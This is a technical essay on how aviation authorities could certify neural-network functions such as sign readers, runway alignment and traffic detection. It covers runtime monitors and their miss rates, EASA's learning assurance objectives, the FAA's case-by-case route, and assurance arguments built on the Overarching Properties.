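Researchers from NASA's Ames Research Center, Boeing, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of York tested a monitor on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline and its heading error. This is also an estimation task, but *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) divides the outputs into five classes of position and three of heading, so TaxiNet can serve as an example of a classifier. The monitor looks for patterns of values inside the network that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees.

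Of 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the monitor's check. Accuracy rose from 62.39 to 65.78 per cent for position and from 69.99 to 76 per cent for heading. The published counts also show how many heading errors the monitor missed.

| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct heading class | 6,935 | 840 |
| Wrong heading class | 2,190 | 1,143 |

The monitor missed 2,190 of 3,333 errors, so m was about 66 per cent; for position, it was about 75 per cent. This may be partly because the rules target large errors, while an estimate just across a class boundary also counts as wrong here. Even so, with e set to 1, a monitor with an m of 66 per cent provides almost no protection.

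Păsăreanu and colleagues then put these rates into a model of the moving aircraft. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. They found that the monitor made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway, and that aborts were very rare. In the model, each new image has an independent 17.9 per cent probability of failing, so ten failures in a row have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But if dirt on the lens caused the first failure, the next nine images would probably fail too.

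In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann studied dirt on the lens in a simulator. Of their two networks for the same estimation task, one was better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, and the other was less sensitive to dirt. Their monitor switches to the second network when it detects dirt in those places, and to a conventionally assured fallback if neither network is suitable.

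He and Schumann say that the monitor provides assurance that the chosen network is safe, although the network itself is unassured. This assurance depends on how accurately they have mapped the conditions in which each network works. They estimated those conditions from simulated runs of about three minutes each, and the paper reports no error rate for the monitor. To avoid rapid switching, one example rule switches only after the image has been blurred for 10 seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 10 knots would travel about 50 metres in that time.

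### The cost of a rejection

When a monitor rejects an output, it turns a possible wrong output into a loss of function. Monitors also reject correct outputs. If f is the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejects, the total rejection rate is

r = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

The TaxiNet monitor rejected 840 of 7,775 correct headings, so f was 10.8 per cent. A stricter threshold usually lowers m and raises f.

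The safety assessment assigns loss of function its own severity and target. When the sign reader only advises the pilot, a missing reading is a small inconvenience, because the pilot can look at the sign. An aircraft that taxis itself may have to stop, which is usually safe on a taxiway but not on an active runway. Suppose the engineers class the loss of a reading as major, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If the aircraft passes ten signs on each four-hour flight, the system must fail to read no more than one sign in 250,000. Few of the monitors described above would come close to that rate without a backup.

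The backup can fail as well. If b is the probability that it fails when the switch selects it, the total rate of harm is

e × m + r × b

For an unbounded classifier, r could be as high as 1, because a perfect monitor would reject every output of a classifier that was always wrong. The backup therefore has to meet the target even if the aircraft uses it all the time. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly require recovery functions to perform safely throughout the complex function's scope. For taxiing, the backup can be as simple as stopping and asking the pilot to read the sign. An aircraft on final approach can't stop, so a landing system needs a backup that can land the aircraft or fly it away from the runway without the network.

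## Approval by development process: learning assurance and the draft rules

A monitor and a backup can limit the harm a network does, but a network in a passenger aircraft would still need approval. One option is for authorities to approve learned models as they have long approved avionics software, by controlling the development process instead of measuring how often the product fails.

The best argument for this approach is that ordinary avionics software has no proven failure rate either. EASA's current concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), explains that safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random, while software reliability is "not quantified per se". Authorities accept a rigorous development process instead of a proven failure rate, even for level A programs that move an airliner's control surfaces. It seems inconsistent to refuse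 a network that reads signs aloud to a pilot because nobody can quantify its failure rate.

### Errors that a good process does not remove

One objection to approval by development process is that a learned model is expected to make errors even when its developers do everything right. The sign-reading networks would enter service even though each misread about one test image in 100, and auditing their development would not remove those errors.

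EASA writes the expected errors into the requirement. Its process is called learning assurance, which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, define by quoting EASA in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. It aims to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalises to new inputs and is robust. The errors to correct are therefore human ones, such as wrong labels or test images that leaked into the training set. A network that misreads one sign in 100 complies with a requirement to read 99 per cent correctly, much as an altimeter complies if it reads within 20 feet of the true height.

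The comparison with an altimeter has a weakness, because a tolerance of 20 feet limits the error of every reading, while a requirement of 99 per cent does not limit how wrong the remaining readings are or how many of them concern the same sign.

EASA also points out that aviation engineers already deal with uncertainty. They often lack precise failure rates for hardware components, and have guidance on allowing for this without compromising safety. For learned models, EASA distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example if the training data contain no signs in snow, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as camera noise, and more data cannot eliminate it. Learning assurance is meant to address epistemic uncertainty. The applicant must minimise aleatory uncertainty as far as practicable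 and assess its effects on the whole system.

These replies show that a process can be useful for a product that makes errors. But while the process replaces a failure rate for ordinary software, someone has to choose a level of performance for a learned model and show that the model reaches it. A network that misses a fifth of all signs can't be certified just because the applicant followed the plan and kept flawless records.

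Ordinary software also has decades of service behind it, so authorities have some reason to believe that the DO-178C process produces safe programs. Learning assurance has no such record. EASA is initially refusing learned items at DAL A or B, citing limited operational experience and the lack of a means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at those levels. The sign reader that steers the aircraft would need one of those levels, so its developer could not yet apply for approval.

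### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V. The left side goes down from aircraft requirements to code, and the right side goes back up through tests of the code, the equipment and the complete system. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the training, making a W. EASA and Daedalean developed learning assurance in two joint projects, the first of which ended in 2020. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) reports that the second project added the steps for putting a trained network on an aircraft computer.

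For the sign reader, engineers would start by writing requirements for the machine learning constituent, EASA's term for one or more models together with the software that prepares their inputs and handles their outputs. The engineers would specify which signs it must read, how often it may miss one, and the operating domain in which these requirements apply.

The engineers then write data requirements that a reviewer can check, such as "The test set shall include 'no entry' signs in low sun at all 30 airports." They collect and label the images, divide them into training, validation and test sets, and verify that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled.

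The next step is training. The applicant must identify the computers and software libraries used for it and, if the safety argument relies on them, must qualify them by showing that they work as intended. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished model. This is sensible, since a network can turn out acceptable or bad whether or not the training program has a fault, so the network's test results matter more than the program's correctness.

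After verifying the trained networks, engineers convert them to run on the aircraft computer and verify them again. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, tests of the separate software and hardware items can't show that the converted network still behaves like the trained one, so engineers have to check this on the integrated system or software. If the manufacturer changes the processor, it must work out which evidence it has to produce again.

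Throughout development, the applicant records how it produced each version of the network, from the raw images to the model on the aircraft. If a network misreads a sign at one airport, an investigator can check whether the training data included that airport. But these records don't link the network's requirements to its parameters.

In EASA's numbered objectives, the prefix DM stands for data management, LM for learning and model, and IMP for implementation. The table lists the objectives that most directly concern performance.

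| Objective | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Verified data that meet stated quality requirements |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Performance metrics, and validation against them on independent data |
| LM-04 | Quantifiable generalisation bounds |
| LM-06 | Evidence that changes to the trained model do not degrade its behaviour |
| LM-09 | An evaluation of the trained model's performance |
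| IMP-06 | The same evaluation for the model that runs on the aircraft |

Bezzecchi and colleagues discuss robustness together with LM-02, LM-04 and LM-05. The applicant must show that small disturbances of the input do not cause large changes in the output, a property engineers often call stability, and that the model behaves acceptably in adverse conditions.

### Whether the objectives require a performance lower bound

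LM-04 comes very close to requiring a performance lower bound for an individual model. EASA expects bounds that hold "for almost all data sets on average over all inputs". "Almost all data sets" corresponds to the confidence level of a performance lower bound, and "on average over all inputs" to an average over the input distribution. A sign-reading network that met LM-04 with a small enough error would therefore have such a bound. The development route makes producing the missing bound part of the process.

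EASA accepts two ways of calculating a generalization bound, from the model's complexity or from its results on evaluation data. The complexity calculation rarely gives a useful figure for a deep network, so applicants usually have to rely on results from held-out images and the assumptions that come with them. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* notes that several areas of the guidance still need research to find practicable means of compliance.

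The requirement for the safety assessment is slightly weaker. If the assessment has to be quantitative, the performance metrics must give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. EASA does not prescribe a confidence level, and it warns that the errors are averages. It acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

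EASA suggests a sequence of steps for getting from a test score to a safety requirement. For the version of the sign reader that brakes the aircraft, engineers might first list the failure modes and choose to measure how often the system misses a "no entry" sign, counting encounters instead of images. Suppose it misses five signs in 2,000 independent test encounters, or 0.25 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.53 per cent, so the engineers add a margin of 0.28 percentage points. If the aircraft encounters two such signs per four-hour flight, the higher rate gives about 2.6 × 10⁻³ missed signs per flight hour.

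If the limit is 10⁻⁵, the rest of the system must catch all but about one in 260 of those misses. EASA expects the applicant to analyse how later processing changes the failure probability, then study the conditions in which errors are most common. If most of the five misses occurred in low sun, the engineers could exclude low sun from the operating domain or add a check for it. If the margin is too large to meet the target, EASA suggests constraining the training further to get a tighter bound, or changing the architecture.

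EASA lets an applicant who only partly meets the objectives on learning assurance and explainability compensate with extra safeguards, which it calls AI safety risk mitigation. A network without a satisfactory generalisation bound might therefore still be acceptable if paired with a sufficiently good monitor. These safeguards can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment, however, so the applicant would still have to justify the failure probabilities of the complete system.

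### How the guidance treats an ensemble

EASA's safety-assessment guidance covers ensembles under its general advice on redundancy. When designers duplicate a function to make it more reliable, the applicant should take particular care to confirm that reliability actually improves, for example by checking that items meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors.

Passing such a check is harder than it sounds, because a correlation that a statistician might call negligible can make joint errors several times as common. Suppose two networks each misread 1 per cent of images. If their errors are uncorrelated, both misread the same image once in 10,000. A correlation of 0.04, on a scale where 1 means that the networks misread exactly the same images, raises the rate to about five in 10,000, five times what the designers had assumed. The measured rate of joint errors is therefore better evidence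 than a low correlation.

The guidance is stricter about using redundancy to lower assurance levels. EASA does not allow a reduction for items within a machine learning constituent, but it allows different constituents of one system to have different levels. The required levels may therefore depend on how the applicant divides the system into constituents. If the three sign-reading networks and their vote form one constituent, as the definition permits, each network has to meet the level assigned to the whole. If each network is its own constituent, the safety analysis could in principle assign them different levels.

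This matters for designs such as the Runway Sign Classifier, whose developers argued that two dissimilar networks at DAL D and a monitor could together satisfy DAL C. EASA's wording leaves unclear whether the agency would accept that argument. But its purpose in refusing DAL reductions seems clear, and it would probably question an applicant who divided an ensemble into separate constituents only to obtain a reduction.

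In practice, EASA asks for a generalisation bound on each model and a conservative estimate of how often the constituent fails. Engineers can get that estimate for an ensemble by testing the combined vote, but they must still provide a bound for each network, even if the result is good.

### Following performance in service

Objective SA-02 covers the data recording that EASA wants for monitoring after approval. Under SA-03, the applicant defines in advance the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether the design assumptions still hold. One anticipated method is to repeat the original safety assessment with data from service.

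For the sign reader, the original assessment might assume that low sun affects 8 per cent of encounters. The plan might require engineers to revise the assessment if low sun affects more than 10 per cent of the encounters recorded in any three months. This monitoring gives the authority a way to find out that an estimate was wrong, which ordinary software approval mostly lacks. It can't justify the first flight, because there are no service data yet.

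### What is binding and what is still a draft

Concept papers are not law. EASA describes the 2024 issue as a first set of usable objectives, but not definitive guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval.

The objectives can nevertheless become binding for a particular aircraft. When the existing certification specifications do not cover a novel feature, EASA can add a special condition, which the applicant must meet like any other requirement. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition for small aeroplanes. It is about a sentence long and requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the first concept paper, published in December 2021. EASA justified it by saying that the existing specifications did not adequately cover explainability and the assessment of ethics, but did not say that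 they lacked a rule on performance.

EASA is drafting general rules to apply the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into a general framework, accompanying guidance, and changes to the rules of each aviation domain. EASA proposed the framework first, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which covers systems that assist people or work with them and that use supervised or unsupervised learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains that a second proposal will carry the framework into the regulations for individual domains, so adopting the first alone would leave much of the work on aircraft certification rules undone.

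The table gives the position in early October 2026.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Special condition SC-AI-01 | April 2022 | Final, and binding on projects to which EASA applies it |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Published guidance, not binding by itself |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
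| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Still to come in September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Planned for mid-2026 | In development; publication unconfirmed |

AVweb reported during EASA's AI conference in September 2026 that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments on the NPA. Proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) calls Issue 3 the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap.

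EUROCAE and SAE, the standards bodies that publish the documents on aircraft system development, are writing the remaining document in the table, ED-324/ARP6983, as a joint industry standard for machine learning. Its role would be like that of DO-178C, which both EASA and the FAA accept as a means of compliance. It follows the same W shape, and DO-178C still applies to the software that runs the finished model.

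The first edition of the standard will cover only DAL C and D, because the working group, which includes the authorities, could not agree on guidance for A and B. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues gave its release date as mid-2026. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, an abstract by Kirov of Collins Aerospace for a 2026 conference, still described the standard as under development. Kirov expects mathematical proof methods to play a large role in assuring learned components, but these methods still suit small networks much better than a camera-based sign reader.

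### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, tells applicants to work within the existing safety framework, propose new methods only where the old ones are clearly insufficient, and start with narrow, low-criticality functions. Like EASA, the FAA will begin with frozen models, which it calls "learned" rather than "learning" AI. It also warns against treating an AI system as a person, because the people who design the system must remain responsible for it.

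Applicants settle the novel points with the FAA in an issue paper, a document that records how a particular project will show compliance. Collins Aerospace did this for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the altitude but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The company described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results in a white paper. The FAA then agreed to a method of compliance at DAL D.

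Bezzecchi and colleagues think this shows that existing processes can accommodate a neural network. One of them works for Collins, and they document an agreed method, not evidence from an aircraft in service. The case is also unusually favourable. The pilot makes the decision, and because a conventional algorithm exists, engineers can presumably compute the right answer for as many inputs as they like, whereas people have to label every image for the sign reader.

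The FAA has also examined the European W-shaped process. Daedalean says that its joint project with the FAA evaluated whether the process could meet the FAA's intent for future policy, and that the project included flight tests of Daedalean's visual landing system. The project's report appeared in 2022.

The two authorities differ most over what the evidence should be about. The FAA is concerned that ED-324/ARP6983 concentrates on the development process when the product to evaluate is the finished model. In meetings with industry, it has listed properties for which it expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence:

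- how closely the outputs agree with the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- the expected error in use, and the statistical confidence in the result
- how sensitive the output is to changes in the input
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

A performance lower bound consists mostly of an expected error and a quantified confidence. An applicant could state both for an ensemble by treating the networks and the vote as one model. The FAA's approach may therefore suit an ensemble whose members have no lower bound slightly better than EASA's, because EASA also examines the individual networks. But the FAA has so far publicly worked through its approach only for a simple advisory function, and nobody outside the agency knows how small an expected error it would require at DAL C.

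In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) set out the evidence such an applicant should bring. They recommend measuring performance during development, when training is complete, and after conversion into the program that will fly. They also ask for evidence on the requirements, the data, the choice of model and algorithm, and the integration into the aircraft. But they don't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, which is what an applicant most needs to know.

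Differences between the authorities could be expensive, because manufacturers usually want to sell an aircraft in both the US and Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that duplicated work could make learned systems uneconomic. They propose joint pilot projects and fuller use of the existing US-EU safety agreement, which lets each authority accept the other's findings. Until then, they advise developers to prepare evidence that satisfies the stricter authority on each point.

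### The first system to reach the authorities

The public case that has progressed furthest is a traffic detector from Daedalean. Cameras on the aircraft film the sky, and a neural network searches the images for other aircraft, including gliders and drones that transmit no position. The system warns the pilot, who can also look out of the window. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* says that its partner Avidyne, an American avionics manufacturer, applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021, with EASA reviewing it at the same time.

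The expected certification date has moved repeatedly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that it was early 2025. In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that it was the end of that year. By that June, the authorities had completed two of their four audits for the aeroplane and helicopter versions, both of which were to meet DAL C. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported that the head of EASA's AI programme later said a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.

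By early October 2026, there were no reports that EASA or the FAA had approved the system. In January, the defence company Destinus bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus (2026) announced that civil work will continue, but most of the uses it lists are military. It also describes Daedalean's technology as "certified", without naming a certificate or an authority. Another system, which warns pilots when they risk running off the end of a runway, might be approved before traffic detection, as Dubois expected in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*.

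The evidence for the traffic detector is mostly unpublished. According to a product description on SourceHere, the detector has had more than 1,200 hours of flight testing and extensive simulation, and it always produces the same output for the same image. Any frozen network has this repeatability, which has no bearing on how often the output is wrong. Even if the detector had worked perfectly for all 1,200 hours, that would show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than about once in 400 hours. That rate is 250 times the usual ceiling for a major failure condition, the class that normally goes with DAL C. An approval at DAL C would therefore have to rest largely on the development process, the simulations and the pilot's own lookout.

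## Approval by explicit argument: the Overarching Properties

Learning assurance gives every applicant the same list of objectives. Alternatively, the applicant explains why a particular system is safe, and the authority judges the explanation. A working group set up by the FAA developed the Overarching Properties for this purpose and published them in 2019. The group holds that an aircraft item is fit for approval if it has three properties: Intent, Correctness and Innocuity.

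Daw and Holloway explain in *From Skepticism to Understanding* how this changes the negotiation. Under a standard such as DO-178C, everyone already agrees on the objectives, and the applicant and the authority discuss only how to meet them. No such agreement exists for a new technology, so the applicant must also propose and justify the objectives. The working group originally wanted to publish fixed criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. It dropped them after case studies in 2018 showed their deficiencies, and applicants must now present an argument that their product has the properties.

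### The three properties

The Overarching Properties define desired behaviour as the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. Defined intended behaviour is the written record of these, usually a set of requirements. The implementation is the hardware or software that the applicant wants approved.

| Property | Definition | How the sign reader could lack it |
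|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour | The requirements cover daylight, but the airline also needs to taxi at night |
| Correctness | The implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions | The vote misses more "no entry" signs than the requirements allow |
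| Innocuity | No part of the implementation beyond what the defined intended behaviour requires has an unacceptable impact | The networks read a red advertisement on a fuel truck as "no entry", and the aircraft brakes on an active runway |

Foreseeable operating conditions include all known normal and abnormal conditions of use. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

A performance lower bound would be evidence for Correctness. Daw and Holloway place the required performance on new inputs under Intent, because it belongs in the requirements. Tests that show whether the system achieves that performance belong under Correctness. If the range of possible inputs is unlimited, the applicant must also explain under Innocuity why the system stays safe on inputs outside the tested range.

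Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because nobody can pick out the parameters that its requirements do not need.

### From a claim to its evidence

An argument for one of the properties consists of a claim, a set of premises, and a justification for concluding the claim from the premises. Each premise is either true or false and needs its own evidence. If a premise is too broad to support directly, the engineers treat it as a claim and split it into narrower premises.

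For the sign reader, the claim might be that the three networks and their vote possess Correctness. It could have three premises:

- The test images represent the operating domain.
- The frozen ensemble met every requirement on those images.
- The converted version on the aircraft computer met them too.

The engineers might split the premise about test images into separate statements about airports, weather and the independence of the images. The evidence for the statement about airports could be a table showing the number of images from each airport.

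A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are gaps, weaknesses or counterarguments that cast doubt on the argument. If the engineers collected images only in summer, that defeats the premise that the images represent the operating domain. They have to collect winter images, restrict the system to summer, or withdraw the claim. An assurance case is the complete structure of claims, premises and evidence.

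### A battery monitor with minor failure effects

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a General Electric (GE) study for the FAA, adapts the properties to neural networks. Its example is a backup battery that keeps the flight data recorder running for 10 minutes after the aircraft loses power. One network estimates the battery's charge and another its long-term health. A monitor calls for a recharge when the charge falls to 30 per cent and a replacement when the health falls to 70 per cent. The worst failure conditions are minor, so DAL D is enough.

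The team wrote eleven premises, four for Intent, five for Correctness and two for Innocuity. Under Intent, for example, the requirements must address every stakeholder constraint and the training data must contain no malicious inputs. The team dropped the premise about malicious inputs at DAL D because training data play a role similar to that of low-level requirements, for which DO-178C does not normally require a review at that level. For several other premises, the proposed evidence is a reviewer's check of a document.

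One Correctness premise states that the test data adequately represent the operating conditions. The data came from four batteries in a NASA laboratory. The team trained the health network on three and tested it on the fourth. Even perfect performance on that battery would have shown only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the network fails on no more than 95 per cent of other batteries. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that this premise may be impossible to guarantee when operating conditions vary continuously.

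Citing later work on the health network, Daw and Holloway report that its developers established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because the data were not representative enough. Under the 2023 version of the argument, they could not have established Innocuity without fully demonstrating Correctness. That version concludes that the monitor is innocuous because its requirements mitigate every failure mode, but this holds only if the monitor meets those requirements. Paul and colleagues themselves call this part of the argument an ad hoc solution.

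### Three cameras on a hypothetical aircraft

In the third phase of its research, the GE team applied the properties to a system whose failure could destroy the aircraft. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the middle of the runway after touchdown. The team assumed DAL A to test its arguments rigorously. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report is not FAA policy.

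Cameras on the nose, the left wing and the right wing each feed a separate neural network through an input filter meant to reject images unlike the training data. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. A flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. The networks are not classifiers, but they have the same redundancy problem as the sign reader, because the aircraft depends on three networks that could all be wrong at the same time.

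Stanford researchers had published images from a flight simulator in which a Cessna 208B moves along one runway at Grant County International Airport. The GE team used a small network that other researchers had trained on 179,327 of these images. Another 26,396 were used for testing. Each image is shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels before it enters the network.

The published score is a loss based on the average squared error of the two estimates, so lower is better. The table compares networks trained on images from one condition with a network trained on all four.

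| Training images | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on afternoon images had a loss 21 times as high at night as in the afternoon. Training on all four conditions helped greatly, and the resulting network did better at night than the one trained only on night images. The team chose the network trained on all four conditions for its study, although that network's loss was still four to six times as high at night as by day.

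None of these figures is an error rate. Suppose the whole loss came from errors in position, measured in metres. A loss of 15.7 could then mean that every estimate was wrong by about 4 metres, or that 15.7 per cent of the estimates were wrong by 10 metres and the rest were perfect. A network with the second pattern of errors would be far more likely to send the aircraft off a narrow runway, but both networks would have the same loss.

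The images also all come from a simulated camera on the right wing, so the results cover at most one of the three channels, on one runway and one type of aircraft. The report contains no results for the nose or left-wing camera.

### The Innocuity argument, premise by premise

The team's Innocuity argument applies to one network together with its input filter, which it treats as a single component. It has two premises:

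1. The component's safety assessment identifies every failure condition, meaning any behaviour of the filter or network that could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. Requirements on the component, or on the components that use its output, mitigate every failure condition identified.

The conclusion follows by contradiction. If some part of the component could have an unacceptable impact, that behaviour would be a failure condition. The assessment would have identified it and some requirement would mitigate it, so no unmitigated danger can remain.

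The reasoning is valid, so the argument is as strong as the evidence for its premises. The team admits that it is hard to prove mathematically that an assessment has found every failure condition of a real-world system. Its own list, which it describes as representative rather than complete, includes inputs unlike the training data and a loss of robustness, where noise or a slight tilt of the image leads to a wrong estimate.

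The team partly avoids this problem by defining failure conditions broadly. A wrong estimate for a valid image counts as one if it could contribute to harm, even if the network is performing as well as expected. One entry in the assessment can therefore cover all harmful wrong estimates, including those with unknown causes. This makes the list easier to complete but does not establish how often such estimates occur, so the argument depends almost entirely on the premise about mitigation.

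The example requirement for mitigating a loss of robustness is that the training data include all known input variations that can affect the output, apart from deliberate attacks. Paul and colleagues call this requirement notional and do not assess its quality. They concede that a network may still be wrong on a valid input that was not in its training data, and that requirements on the network cannot prevent this. The network has no information beyond its training with which to detect the mistake, so a later component has to catch it.

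This concession led the team to change its argument. In the 2023 version, requirements on the network component had to mitigate every failure mode. In the new version, requirements on later components can also mitigate them. For the Innocuity claim, it is enough that these requirements exist and would be sufficient if met. Engineers verify separately that the later components meet them, using conventional standards or the Overarching Properties.

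Neither premise gives "mitigate" a numerical meaning. A requirement mitigates dangerous estimates to some extent whether it catches half of them or misses only one in a billion. For a catastrophic failure condition, safety assessors need to know what fraction the requirement misses.

### Three estimates that agree and are wrong

The only example of a requirement on a later component is that the flight management system must announce a failure to determine the lateral position when the estimates from all three channels disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

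Suppose the aircraft is 6 metres left of the centreline, and two estimates disagree if they differ by more than 1 metre. The table shows what would happen if each set of estimates lasted for 10 cycles and the flight management system followed the majority, although the report does not specify how the system should combine the estimates.

| Estimated metres left of the centreline | Alert | Result |
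|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 | No | Correct steering |
| 6, 6, 0 | No | Correct steering, because the wrong channel loses the vote |
| 6, 0, 0 | No | No correction, because the right channel loses the vote |
| 0, 0, 0 | No | No correction |
| 6, 3, 0 | Yes | The system reports that it has no reliable position |

The requirement does not help when all three channels agree on the wrong position. The aircraft stays 6 metres to the left while every estimate puts it on the centreline. A looser reading of "all three disagree", in which a single dissenting channel is enough for an alert, would catch two wrong channels outvoting the right one, but still not all three being wrong together.

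The three channels could plausibly agree on a wrong position because they share the same runway, light and weather. The network's loss was highest at night, and darkness affects all three cameras at once. Earlier experiments on redundant programs and networks also found many more shared errors than would be expected if errors were independent. The report does not specify how the three networks should differ.

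The alert requirement also does not define disagreement, although two estimates of a continuous quantity are almost never identical, and it does not specify the length of a cycle. If a cycle lasted one second, like the interval between the simulated images, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would cover about 310 metres before the alert. It would move about 11 metres sideways in that distance if its nose were 2 degrees off the centreline.

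An alert is also of little use if nobody can act on it. The team considers one version in which a human can override the autopilot and another with no human supervision. The second would need a further requirement specifying what the aircraft must do after an alert.

Paul and colleagues do not test the three channels together, and they give no bound on the error of any one channel or on how often the channels are wrong together. They leave quantifying failure probabilities for learned models to future work. They say they chose redundancy as a simple illustration, and that challenging questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate the arguments.

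A joint test would be a useful start but far from enough for DAL A. If all three channels had processed 26,396 independent sets of images without a shared dangerous error, the rate of such errors could be as high as 0.011 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With one landing per four-hour flight, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour allows four failures in a billion landings. Supporting that limit by testing alone would take about 750 million independent landings without a failure.

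### The same properties, different evidence

How much the argument can establish depends heavily on the system. Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, used the Overarching Properties to define and assess means of compliance for three published systems. They found some common features in the three arguments, but the strategies differed with the technology and its use. Daw and Holloway summarise the main evidence for each:

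| System | Main subjects of the argument |
|---|---|
| Camera-based runway landing guidance | Quality of the training data, performance metrics, and detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Collision avoidance by a network that imitates a validated logic table | Formal verification and safety nets during flight |
| Engine condition monitoring with a model that uses physics | Evidence from transferring a model to a new task, and the model's behaviour |

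Unlike the two camera systems, the collision-avoidance system has a logic table that gives the right answer, so engineers can compare the network with it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that checks a network against lookup tables at every point of a grid covering the input space and stores every deviation. An argument based on this check contains a bound, because every error on the grid is known.

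No comparable check is possible for the runway cameras. Even if each of the 128 pixels had only 256 shades of grey, there would be about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, and no table gives the right position for each. The makers of a camera system can still use an estimate in their argument. Durand and colleagues centred theirs on an estimated failure probability for their runway detector, which a reviewer could see and criticise.

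In 2024, Luettig and colleagues studied a peripheral detector that identifies lamps and other devices from current and voltage. It is closer to the sign reader because it is a classifier. One network compresses the measured curve and reconstructs it, and the system rejects the device if the reconstruction is poor. Otherwise, a second network identifies the device. The same method could serve cabin lighting at DAL D or emergency lighting at DAL A. For emergency lighting, the safety assessment found that a common-mode failure would be unacceptable, so parts of the system have to be redundant and dissimilar.

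Luettig and colleagues assessed this system with both EASA's learning assurance process and the Overarching Properties. They report that it complied with EASA's development process and achieved key objectives, though many others did not apply because EASA wrote them for systems that work with people. The assessment against the Overarching Properties revealed several defeaters in the machine-learning technology. According to Daw and Holloway, the difficulties were in specifying the operating domain and determining how much verification covers, which other approaches had left implicit. This is only one case study, and Daw co-wrote it, but it suggests that an argument can expose problems in a system that has followed the prescribed process.

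### Whether an argument hides a missing number

Delseny and colleagues object in their white paper that the properties are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance and must be refined before applicants can use them. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets the same properties cover very different technologies. They cite more than a dozen case studies showing that engineers can construct arguments based on the properties, but they do not report that any authority has approved a learned system based on one.

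A more serious objection is that an argument can seem complete when a number is missing. In the Innocuity argument for the runway system, two reasonable premises lead to the conclusion that no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact. A reader can follow every step without learning how often the three channels will agree on a wrong position. The gap would be obvious in a fault tree, because the calculation can't be completed without that probability.

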